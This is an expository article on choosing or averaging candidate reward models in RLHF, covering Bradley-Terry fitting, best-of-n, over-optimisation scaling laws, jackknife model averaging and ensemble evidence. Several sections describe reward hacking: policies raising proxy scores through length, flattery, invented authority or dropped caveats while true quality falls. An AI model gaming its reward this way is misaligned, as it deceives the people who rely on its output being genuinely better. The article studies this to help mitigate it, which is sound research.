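# Choosing or averaging reward models: cross-validation weights, unstable selection and over-optimisation

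## Reward models, over-optimisation and the choice among candidates

A reward model is trained to predict which responses people prefer, and gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train a language model to give better answers, or to filter the answers it produces. Using them for training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) still list RLHF among the techniques for fine-tuning and aligning large language models, alongside reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

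A developer often ends up with several candidate reward models that fit the preference data about equally well. The developer can select the one that scores best on held-out data, meaning data not used for fitting, or average the candidates' scores. The average can use equal weights or weights fitted to held-out data, as in jackknife model averaging, which minimises leave-one-out squared error. Another option is to score cautiously by marking down responses on which the candidates disagree. The choice matters because each candidate only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard against an approximation can raise its score without getting any better.

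### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so preference data mostly come in pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. The record contains the prompt x, the preferred response and the rejected one.

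The standard way to turn such records into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a scoring function r, it sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the observed choices most probable, or equivalently the r with the smallest average log loss:

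loss = −average of log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Ranking a pair correctly with a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss, while ranking it incorrectly with the same gap adds about 3.05, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on this loss.

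The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding any constant C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the loss nor the ranking of those responses. The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied such a case, in which developers use reward models to pick training data from a large pool. Subtracting each prompt's mean score did not change the rankings within prompts, but it made the selected data less helpful.

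The constants also matter for some ways of combining candidates. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if each candidate has its own C(x), the minimum or median across candidates is meaningless. They add a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The constants don't affect how a plain average ranks responses to the same prompt, because the average of the constants is also a constant.

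### Where the candidates come from

The easiest way to get a second candidate is to change the random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues crossed five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. This much disagreement could not be inferred from the accuracy figures. Some of it will be between responses of nearly equal merit, so a different pick is not necessarily worse.

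Other differences between candidate reward models are larger. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the candidates in *RewardBench 2* from different base models, with different mixtures of preference data, learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. One data mixture improved factual accuracy, another improved safety and keeping to the question, and combining them gave a higher average score than either alone.

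Even the rule for recording a preference affects the labels. In experiments where a large model supplies the labels, the preferred response can be the one with the higher score, or it can be drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, applied both rules to 300,000 comparisons and got different labels for 33.6% of them. When human raters disagree, developers face a similar choice between keeping every verdict and recording only the majority's.

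Most developers then choose the reward model with the highest held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Public benchmarks make this easy. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in most domains the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing would be 25% accurate.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the answers picked from 16 attempts. The benchmark was much less helpful when they ran reinforcement learning with 17 of the models. Well-matched reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, and some of the top scorers produced worse ones because they had been built on a different base model from the one in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training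 reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and likewise reports that RewardBench scores were useful overall but did not always predict the result.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

The model that developers train, or whose outputs they filter, is called the policy. The simplest way to optimise it is best-of-n, which means drawing n responses to a prompt, scoring them all, and keeping the highest-scoring one. This needs no training but takes more computation for each answer.

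The usual measure of how far it moves the policy from its starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between a response's probability under the new distribution and under the old one. For best-of-n the textbook formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, we replace each response by its percentile u in the score ranking. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The distance grows slowly with n, from about 1.8 for sixteen draws to about 5.9 for a thousand.

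Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, treated as an equality in many papers, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, which can never move further than log 2 (about 0.69) however many draws are taken, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is a good approximation when no single response is likely to appear twice among the n draws, as is generally true of long free-form answers at moderate n.

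Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective is to maximise

average score − τ × KL(policy, starting model).

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and τ sets its size. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r(x, y)/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, which cancels the constant C(x). A small τ therefore pushes the policy hard towards high scores. Developers approximate this solution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which updates the policy in small steps. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

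### What happens when optimisation goes too far

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quantified this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. Its score, the gold reward, stood in for true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth of those for validation, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a smaller model's score, the proxy reward, and measured how the gold reward changed.

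The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward went on rising. That pattern is over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL distance, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the early gains and β the rate at which they wear off; both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it out of sample up to n = 60,000.

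Larger proxies had a smaller β, meaning that the gold reward declined more slowly. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n, so KL distance is a poor measure for comparing the two. The KL penalty had no more effect than stopping early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, though the team warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

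They found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. This seems at odds with the seed experiments, but most of the data points behind the finding were averages over several seeds, and averaging hides the variation between seeds that a developer with a single candidate is exposed to.

The case for averaging reward models depends on why the gold reward eventually falls. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. This ratio is below one but never negative, so such noise cannot cause the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to optimisation pushing responses outside the range of the training data. For instance, if longer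 answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy keeps adding points for length after length has stopped helping. Averaging several candidates reduces independent noise but does not weaken a pattern that all of them learned from the same data.

Later work has mostly extended these findings. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winning bid tends to be an overestimate, and prove that under fairly general conditions true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, find that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

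Aouad and colleagues repeated the proxy and gold experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. By their account, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More data therefore helps very slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the attainable gain by at most about 1.4.

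Current reward models still make mistakes that optimisation can exploit. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test built from 1,203 pairs of responses. Each pair contains a sound response and one with a deliberate flaw, such as invented authority, a missing step in the reasoning or polished prose that answers a different question. In the legal and compliance pairs, the two responses are almost equal in length, so length alone cannot identify the sound one. Eight open reward models scored the sound response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, was not the most accurate.

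The averages hide some bad failures. When the flaw was the removal of proper caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the sound response higher only 21% of the time, and none of the eight models exceeded 78%. On one type of fake authority, the results ranged from 34% to 98%. The test used prepared pairs and involved no optimisation, so it shows that these weaknesses exist but doesn't measure how often training would lead a model to exploit them.

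### Two claims about averaging

Averaging candidates could work better than picking a single winner for two reasons. The result would depend less on chance, such as which seed happened to come out ahead on a few hundred held-out comparisons. The average could also leave less error for optimisation to exploit, which is the claim in the title of Coste, Anwar and colleagues' *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

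A simple decomposition separates them. Write candidate k's score as

r_k = g + s + e_k,

where g is true quality, s is the shared error that every candidate makes on the same responses, and e_k is an error peculiar to candidate k. If the e_k are independent and equally large, averaging five candidates cuts the variance of that part to a fifth. The shared error s comes through untouched.

Suppose every candidate reward model scores long answers too highly, and the candidates otherwise differ only by small random errors. Averaging them makes the result more repeatable, so training the policy again with a fresh set of candidates produces much the same policy. But the policy will be just as long-winded each time, because averaging reduces only the small random errors and leaves the shared bias for the policy to exploit.

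Conversely, averaging can reduce over-optimisation even when selection is stable. For example, five candidates might each give an undeserved bonus of the same size for a different trick, such as using bullet points or flattery. A policy trained hard against any one of them would learn its trick and lose about the same amount of quality, so the choice of candidate would barely matter and averaging would have little instability to remove. But averaging would also cut each bonus to a fifth, perhaps making it too small to offset the loss of quality elsewhere in the score.

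The two claims also need different measurements. To test for steadiness, an experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure with new seeds or new data and compare the spread of gold reward across the repeats. To test for exploitable error, they have to compare how high average gold reward peaks as optimisation increases, and how much optimisation it takes to reach that peak. An experiment that reports only average gold reward can settle whether there is less error to exploit, but not how much results vary between runs.

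## The case for weights chosen by cross-validation

Averaging candidates with equal weights gives a poor candidate as much influence as a good one and double-counts near-identical candidates. The alternative is to estimate the weights from data, and the best-understood way to do that is jackknife model averaging (JMA). Hansen and Racine (2012) developed it for regression problems in economics in *Jackknife model averaging*. "Jackknife" is an old statistical term for leaving out one observation at a time.

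In 1992, Wolpert proposed fitting combination weights to held-out predictions, and Breiman applied the idea to regressions in 1996. Statisticians call this practice stacking. Hansen and Racine learned of both papers only after submitting their own, and remarked that the earlier work relied only on simulations. Their main addition was a proof that the weights are, in a certain sense, the best available.

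### From held-out errors to weights

Suppose there are n observations, each with inputs, such as a person's schooling, and an outcome yᵢ, such as their wage. Let yᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ, where μᵢ is the average outcome for people with those inputs and eᵢ is noise. Several candidate regressions estimate μᵢ, and JMA sets their weights in four steps.

1. Leave out observation i, fit candidate m to all the others, and use it to predict yᵢ. Do this for every observation and every candidate.
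2. Subtract each prediction from the outcome to get the held-out error ẽᵢₘ. Least-squares regressions need no refitting here, because the held-out error equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ. The number hᵢ, called the leverage, measures how much yᵢ contributes to its own fitted value.
3. For every pair of candidates m and l, multiply their held-out errors on each observation and average the products. These averages form a square matrix S.
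4. Find the weights w that minimise w′Sw, the sum of wₘ·wₗ·Sₘₗ over all pairs, subject to every weight being at least zero and the weights adding up to one.

The diagonal of S holds each candidate's mean squared error on held-out data. The other entries are large when two candidates err in the same direction on the same observations. Because the weights add up to one, the error of the averaged prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' errors. The mean square of this error over the held-out observations is w′Sw, so the criterion is the held-out mean squared error of the averaged prediction. Minimising it is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves almost instantly.

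Selection by cross-validation is the special case in which one candidate gets all the weight. If that candidate is m, w′Sw reduces to the mth diagonal entry of S, and selection picks the candidate with the smallest such entry. It ignores the off-diagonal entries, which measure how much the candidates' errors overlap.

The errors have to be held out because a flexible candidate can fit the noise in its own training data and look better than it is. With observation i left out, the prediction cannot depend on eᵢ. *Nonparametric Sieve Regression* (Hansen, 2014) shows that this is enough to rank candidates, because the expected squared error on a new observation equals the noise variance plus the expected squared error in estimating μ, and the noise variance is the same for every candidate.

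The same reasoning applies to the whole matrix. Noise with variance σ² adds about σ² to every entry of S, which raises w′Sw by about σ² whatever the weights. An error that all candidates share also raises every entry equally if it is unrelated to their individual errors, so it does not change which weights are best either.

Hansen and Racine keep the weights non-negative because a negative weight makes the average inadmissible when the candidates are nested linear regressions, each containing the previous one as a special case. An average is inadmissible if some other estimator is never worse and sometimes better. For reward models, a more practical reason is that a negative weight would raise the proxy reward of responses that one of the candidates scores badly.

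### A worked example

Take two candidates with held-out squared errors of 1.0 and 1.2 and a cross-product of 0.2. For two candidates the best weight on the first has a simple formula:

w₁ = (S₂₂ − S₁₂) / (S₁₁ + S₂₂ − 2S₁₂) = (1.2 − 0.2) / (1.0 + 1.2 − 0.4) = 0.56.

The second candidate gets the remaining 0.44, although it is the worse of the two. The average has a held-out error of 0.64, more than a third lower than the better candidate's. Equal weights would give 0.65, so most of the gain comes from averaging rather than from tuning the weights.

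If the cross-product rises to 1.0 and the other values stay the same, the formula gives w₁ = 0.2/0.2 = 1, so all the weight goes to the first candidate and averaging becomes selection. Equal weights would then give 1.05, slightly worse than the better candidate alone. With two candidates, the weaker one gets weight only if the cross-product is smaller than the stronger one's error. If the cross-product is larger, the formula would make the weaker one's weight negative, and the constraint sets it to zero.

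In a third case, fitted weights can correct for duplicate models. Suppose candidates A and B are identical, with an error of 1.0, and C has the same error but a cross-product of only 0.2 with each of them. Equal weights put two thirds of the total on what is effectively one model and give an error of 0.64. The best weights put half on C and half on A and B together, which gives an error of 0.60. The split between A and B doesn't affect the error, so a low weight on A would not be evidence that A is a bad model.

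### The optimality theorem

Finding the weights that minimise the true expected squared error would require knowing μ. The error these ideal weights would give is the oracle risk. Hansen and Racine prove that the expected error with JMA weights, divided by the oracle risk, tends to one as the sample grows. Using a single candidate and averaging all candidates equally are both particular choices of weights, so with enough data JMA should do about as well as the best of these options, or better.

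The theorem applies to linear estimators, whose predictions are weighted sums of the observed outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Least squares, ridge regression and nearest-neighbour averages all qualify. For regressions fitted by least squares, it also needs the following:

- **Independent observations.** The data must be a random sample, which excludes time series.
- **Bounded error moments.** The variance of the noise must stay above some positive level, and extreme noise must be rare. The proof restricts each weight to a grid of multiples of 1/N and needs 4(N + 1) bounded moments, so steps of a tenth require the 44th. Normally distributed noise meets this for any grid, and in practice Hansen and Racine ignore the grid.
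- **No influential single observation.** Every leverage must shrink towards zero as the sample grows.
- **Few non-nested candidates.** The theorem allows any number of nested candidates. Otherwise, the number of candidates with the same number of coefficients must stay bounded or grow very slowly.
- **No candidate exactly right.** Every candidate must be misspecified, however many data there are.

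The last condition matters because a correct candidate of fixed size makes the oracle risk fall in proportion to 1/n. The error added by estimating the weights can then remain a fixed fraction of the oracle risk, so the ratio of the two risks need not approach one, even though both are tiny. For reward models, this is the least worrying condition on the list.

The theorem guarantees less than "optimal" suggests. It concerns only the best average of the given candidates, which may be poor if all of them are poor, and Hansen and Racine point out that an estimator outside the set may do better. It measures quality by squared error on new data drawn in the same way as the sample. The restriction to such data matters a good deal here, because a policy trained against a reward model produces responses unlike the sample. The theorem also gives no sample size at which the ratio is close to one, so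 experiments have to determine that.

### Simulations and wage data

In the simulations, the outcome depended on infinitely many inputs with steadily shrinking coefficients, so every candidate was wrong. The candidates were nested regressions that used progressively more of the inputs. Hansen and Racine used samples of 25 to 100 observations and 9 to 14 candidates, and averaged the results over 10,000 draws for each setting. They compared JMA with selection by cross-validation and by AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise complexity. They also compared it with Mallows averaging, an earlier method of Hansen's that chooses weights to minimise in-sample error plus a penalty based on an estimate of the noise.

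Jackknife model averaging (JMA) had the lowest expected error at every reported sample size and signal strength. Mallows averaging was nearly as good when the noise had the same variance everywhere. When the variance differed between observations, JMA's lead was clearly larger, especially when the signal was weak.

In their test on real data, Hansen and Racine predicted the logarithm of hourly earnings for 526 people from the 1976 US Current Population Survey. They split the sample at random 1,000 times, fitted every method to one part, and took the median squared error on the other. They did this for 30 models of increasing size, and again for 11 models that ranged from a single predictor to cubic terms with interactions (64 coefficients). The table gives errors relative to JMA's, so a figure above 1 means JMA predicted better.

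| People used for fitting | Selection by cross-validation, 30 models | Selection by cross-validation, 11 models | Mallows averaging, 30 models | Mallows averaging, 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 4.46 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 300 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 400 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

JMA's advantage over selection was 1% to 7% with the first set of models and almost zero with the second. In one cell, with 100 people and 11 models, selection by cross-validation did slightly better, at 0.98. Mallows averaging scored 4.46 in the same row, which is a reason for caution about methods that need an estimate of the noise. It took its estimate from a large model.

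Neither experiment included equal weights, the comparison a developer with five similar reward models would most want. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (Qu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) compared estimated weights with equal ones in two applications. Estimated weights predicted better in the first, which used 63 models and 414 house prices in Taipei, because the larger models were more accurate. Equal weights did better in the second, which used 20 models with one predictor each to predict the equity premium (the return on shares above that on safe assets).

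### A version for reward models

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a combined reward as a weighted sum of the candidates' scores. It mentions Bayesian averaging and a learned fusion network among the ways to combine them. Cross-validation can also set the weights, but it can't use the usual difference between outcome and prediction on held-out data, because preference data record choices rather than numerical outcomes.

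For comparison i, let dᵢₖ be the gap that candidate k puts between the two responses, meaning its score for the preferred one minus its score for the rejected one. The gap of the average is then w₁dᵢ₁ + … + w_K·dᵢ_K. A version of JMA for reward models would go like this:

1. Split the prompts into, say, five folds, and keep all comparisons for a prompt in the same fold. Two comparisons for one prompt often share a response, so a candidate trained on one of them has an unfair start on the other. Near-duplicate prompts belong together for the same reason. Each fold should also contain a similar mix of sources, since preference data, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) points out, are noisy, often rely on language models as judges, and come from many places.
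2. Train each candidate five times, leaving out one fold each time, and compute its gaps on the fold left out.
3. Put the candidates on a common scale by multiplying each one's scores by a positive number, chosen to minimise that candidate's own held-out log loss.
4. Choose non-negative weights that add up to one and minimise the held-out log loss of the average: −average of log sigmoid(w₁dᵢ₁ + … + w_K·dᵢ_K).
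5. Train each candidate once more on all the data, apply the scales and weights, and use the weighted sum as the proxy reward.

Step 4 is easy because the log loss is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. With a handful of candidates, the calculation takes seconds on a laptop.

Step 2 takes the most compute. Five candidates and five folds require 25 training runs, plus five more at the end. A developer could instead train each candidate once and fit the weights to a single held-out set, which is the simplest form of stacking. This is the only option for downloaded reward models. It works only if none of them was trained on the held-out comparisons, which can be hard to establish for public datasets.

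Step 3 puts the candidates on a common scale because the weights must add up to one. If one candidate's scores spread ten times as widely as another's, the first candidate will dominate an equal average of the two. The constants C(x) need no adjustment, because they cancel in the gaps. A developer could instead skip step 3 and drop the requirement that the weights add up to one, which turns step 4 into a logistic regression with non-negative coefficients and no intercept.

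Averaging candidates that make different mistakes can lower log loss, as it can squared error. For example, on two held-out comparisons, candidate A has gaps of 3 and −1, so it gets the first right and the second wrong. Candidate B has gaps of −1 and 3. Each has an average log loss of 0.68. Their equal average has a gap of 1 on both comparisons, so it gets both right, with a loss of 0.31. If B's gaps were also 3 and −1, the loss would stay at 0.68 after averaging.

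Averaging the predicted probabilities of preference and minimising squared error would stay closer to the original method, and the matrix S would apply unchanged. But best-of-n and reinforcement learning require a score for each individual response, and an average of several Bradley-Terry probabilities does not generally correspond to such scores.

Averaging also makes the KL penalty effectively stronger. When candidates disagree, their scores partly cancel, so the average has a narrower spread than the candidates do. In the ideal solution, the policy depends on the score divided by the penalty coefficient τ, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling τ. An experiment that trains one policy on a single candidate and another on the average, with the same τ, therefore partly compares a weaker penalty with a stronger one. Comparing the two policies at equal KL distance avoids this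 problem.

### What the theorems cover

The 2012 theorem does not apply to this procedure. A fine-tuned network is not a linear estimator, because its scores depend on the labels through thousands of small updates to millions or billions of parameters, as well as on the starting weights and the random seed. The outcomes are also choices, the loss is not squared error, and comparisons that share a prompt are not independent. Hansen and Racine note that they need linearity for the proof but not to define the method, so a developer can still compute the weights, but without the theorem's guarantee.

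Work from 2024 and 2025 removes some of these obstacles. The closest match is *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation* (2025). Wan, Fang and Jiang average candidate models that each predict from a weighted sum of some of the inputs and are fitted with a convex loss. They choose the averaging weights by minimising the same loss over J held-out folds. When all candidates are wrong, the ratio of the average's excess loss (its expected loss minus the lowest achievable) to that of the best weights tends to one. The result covers cross-entropy, including the Bradley-Terry log loss, and allows more candidates than observations.

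Wan and colleagues average the indices before applying the loss, just as step 4 averages the gaps before applying the sigmoid. If a developer freezes a language model and trains only the final layer that turns its internal features into a score, the gap is a linear index, because it is a weighted sum of differences in features. Provided that the comparisons are independent and the other assumptions hold, the theorem could cover candidates that use different subsets of those features, but not candidates in which training changes the whole network.

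Wan and colleagues also study the weights, a question Hansen and Racine had left open. With a fixed set of candidates, the distance between the fitted weights and the best ones shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If some candidates are exactly right, the total weight on them tends to one as n grows.

Yu, Zhang and Liang (2024), in *Unified optimal model averaging with a general loss function based on cross-validation*, address observations that are not independent. Their data may contain several related observations per subject, such as repeated measurements of one patient, so they leave out a whole subject at a time. Leaving out a whole prompt applies the same idea to reward models. One of their examples has yes-or-no outcomes and a log loss, although it averages probabilities rather than indices. They also give an approximation that avoids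 most of the refitting.

Their theorem is the most promising for neural networks because its main condition concerns a candidate's predictions, not its internal form. As the data grow, the predictions must settle on a fixed limit, and leaving out one subject must not change that limit. Their examples are all regression-type models, for which statisticians know how to check this. Whether a fine-tuned network meets the condition is an open question. Eisenstein and colleagues found disagreement between seeds, which is a reason not to assume that retraining on more data would lead to the same scores each time.

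Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, prove a similar result for stacked Bayesian linear regressions and discuss how an existing result carries over to logistic regressions. Gu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions*, allow losses that penalise overestimates and underestimates differently. They use J-fold cross-validation because the leverage shortcut is not available for these losses, so leaving out one observation at a time would require n separate fits.

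An asymmetric loss has some appeal for reward models because optimisation favours responses that a proxy overrates. In Gu and colleagues' formula, setting the asymmetry parameter to 0.25 penalises an overestimate three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. But their method needs a numerical outcome for each observation. A developer would have to collect ratings of single responses, because a comparison doesn't show whether a score was too high or too low.

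### Evidence on reward models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this procedure on reward models, which would mean fitting the weights to held-out log loss across folds of prompts and then optimising a policy against the weighted average. Several studies have tested similar procedures.

*BaseReward* (2025) comes closest to testing weights chosen by cross-validation. It studies multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images as well as text. It combined two reward models built on different base models, weighting each in proportion to either its accuracy or its average gap on 1,000 validation comparisons, and compared both methods with a plain mean. The table shows average benchmark accuracy, in per cent.

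| Reward model | Images and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate (Qwen 2.5 VL 7B) | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| Second candidate (InternVL 3 8B) | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Weights from validation accuracy | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Weights from average gap | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Plain mean | 82.6 | 80.7 |

The plain mean did better than either set of validation weights, although the second candidate scored slightly higher than the mean on text alone. Adding a third reward model trained only on text raised the plain mean's text score to 82.7.

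This is stronger evidence against crude validation weights than against JMA. Both crude schemes rate each candidate separately, in effect using only the diagonal of S and ignoring the overlap between errors. Weighting by average gap also favours candidates whose scores spread widely, which already dominate an average. The size of the difference is also puzzling, because unless the two candidates' validation accuracies were far apart, weights proportional to accuracy would have been close to one half each, and the result should have been close to the plain mean.

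*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It combines ten judges' scores to predict preference ratings generated for 14 personas, using 80% of 2,000 examples for fitting and 20% for testing. The learned combination explained more of the variation in the ratings than the mean of the ten judges or the best single judge. Just rescaling the mean or the best judge with a linear regression gave a modest improvement over using them unscaled, which suggests that a common scale helps. The learned combination did not have to use non-negative weights that add up to one, so this is evidence for fitting a combination to data in general.

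Both comparisons measured agreement with existing labels. *BaseReward* also trains a policy by reinforcement learning, but with a single reward model because computing power was limited.

Studies that optimise a policy against several reward models mostly combine them by fixed rules. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation of their candidates' scores. On the helpfulness task, with the weakest KL penalty and the largest candidates that differed only in fine-tuning seed, the final rewards were 2.56, 2.47 and 2.48 respectively. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares an ensemble, the worst-case score, and a single model with the candidates' averaged parameters, over several rounds of training. The three performed similarly except at intermediate KL distances, and the paper recommends choosing between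 them by how much computation they need. Its reward models had only 70 and 160 million parameters, and the larger size helped the ensemble and the worst-case rule most.

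## The case for picking one model, and when averaging beats it

Most developers select a single reward model, with good reason. An average of five candidates needs five scoring passes for each response, so best-of-16 takes 80 passes per prompt instead of 16, and reinforcement learning needs five times as many scoring passes throughout training. A single model is also easier to inspect. If a policy starts to open every answer with a compliment, the developer can score answers with and without the compliment to see how much it adds. With an average, the reward for compliments may come from one candidate or several, and removing it may mean retraining more than one model.

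Selection also loses little when one candidate is clearly the best. Suppose two candidates have true accuracies of 75% and 70%, and they disagree on 20% of comparisons. In a test on 1,000 held-out comparisons, the worse candidate would score higher only about once in 5,000 tests.

Picking one model also avoids having to estimate weights. Fitting weights involves searching over every mixture of the candidates, so it can overfit the noise in the held-out comparisons more than choosing among five models can. Hansen and Racine's theorem shows that this extra error becomes negligible only as the sample grows, and JMA's lead over selection in their wage data was small.

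Selecting or averaging makes little difference when all the candidate models leave out the same structure. In *When and when not to use optimal model averaging*, Schomaker and Heumann (2018) simulated 500 observations with ten inputs. The outcome depended on three of them, partly through a squared term and an interaction, but the ordinary regression candidates were all linear. The mean squared prediction error was 22.34 for selection by AIC, 22.36 for Bayesian averaging, 22.39 for Mallows averaging, and 22.38 for the full regression with no selection or averaging. An older averaging scheme that derives its weights from AIC did much worse, at 31.72.

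A wider set of candidates helped more. Schomaker and Heumann used cross-validation to combine the linear models with random forests, additive models and regressions with interactions, and reduced the error to 21.47. Adding JMA and two other averaging methods to the set lowered it to 21.12. Averaging produced these gains too, but only once some candidates could represent what the linear models missed.

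### Lower error does not settle the uncertainty

Schomaker and Heumann argue that papers often mix up two schools of model averaging when they present it as a remedy for uncertainty about which model is right. The older school averages models to get standard errors and confidence intervals large enough to account for the analyst not knowing which model to use. The newer school, which includes JMA, picks the weights that minimise prediction error, a calculation that doesn't produce an interval.

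In 5,000 simulated datasets, 95% intervals for an input with a small true effect contained that effect only 44% of the time after model selection. Mallows averaging raised this to 60% and the older AIC weights to 79%, while the full regression reached 95%. Mallows averaging fell short partly because its candidate models were nested and added this input near the end. Averaging over all subsets of the inputs raised its coverage to 88%.

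Averaging reward models with weights that minimise held-out loss gives a single score for each response, but no estimate of how much that score would change with fresh preference data or new seeds.

### How unstable selection can be

Now suppose that the two candidates have true accuracies of 70.5% and 70.0% and that, as before, exactly one of them is right on 20% of comparisons. The better one alone is right on 10.25% of comparisons, and the worse one alone on 9.75%. Over 1,000 held-out comparisons, the better candidate gets 5 more right on average, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 14. Picking the higher scorer, with a coin toss to settle ties, therefore selects the worse candidate about 36% of the time.

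With 10,000 comparisons, the worse candidate still wins about 13% of the time, and reducing that to below 5% takes about 22,000 comparisons. Two developers with separate sets of 1,000 comparisons would choose different winners 46% of the time.

Selection picks the worse candidate 36% of the time, but this lowers accuracy by an average of only 0.18 percentage points. However, the candidates differ in correctness on one comparison in five, so a change of winner changes many of the preferences that the policy learns from and can lead to a different policy, even when the reward models are equally accurate.

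The winner's held-out score also tends to overstate its accuracy. If five candidates all had a true accuracy of 70%, and exactly one model in each pair was right on 20% of comparisons, the best score on 1,000 held-out comparisons would average about 71.2%. To get an unbiased estimate, a developer has to test the winner again on comparisons that weren't used to choose it.

Leo Breiman gave the standard account of this problem in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (1996). He calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the predictors it produces. By this definition, selecting a different but nearly identical model is harmless, because the predictions hardly change.

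Breiman (1995), in *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, ranked three ways of fitting a regression by stability. Choosing a subset of the inputs is unstable because each input is either dropped or included at full strength, so a few observations can change the result a great deal by moving an input across the threshold for inclusion. Ridge regression keeps every input and shrinks the coefficients, so it has no such threshold and is very stable. The garrote, which shrinks some coefficients and removes others, falls in between.

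Bagging is a way of turning this instability to advantage. Breiman (1994), in *Bagging Predictors*, resampled the training data with replacement many times, fitted the same method to each new dataset and averaged the predictions. He found substantial gains for decision trees and for subset selection, and called the instability of the method the vital element. A short identity explains why. If f is the prediction from one training set and f̄ is the average over many, then for any fixed target y

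average of (y − f)² = (y − f̄)² + variance of f.

Averaging removes the variance term. If the method gives nearly the same prediction every time, there is almost nothing to remove.

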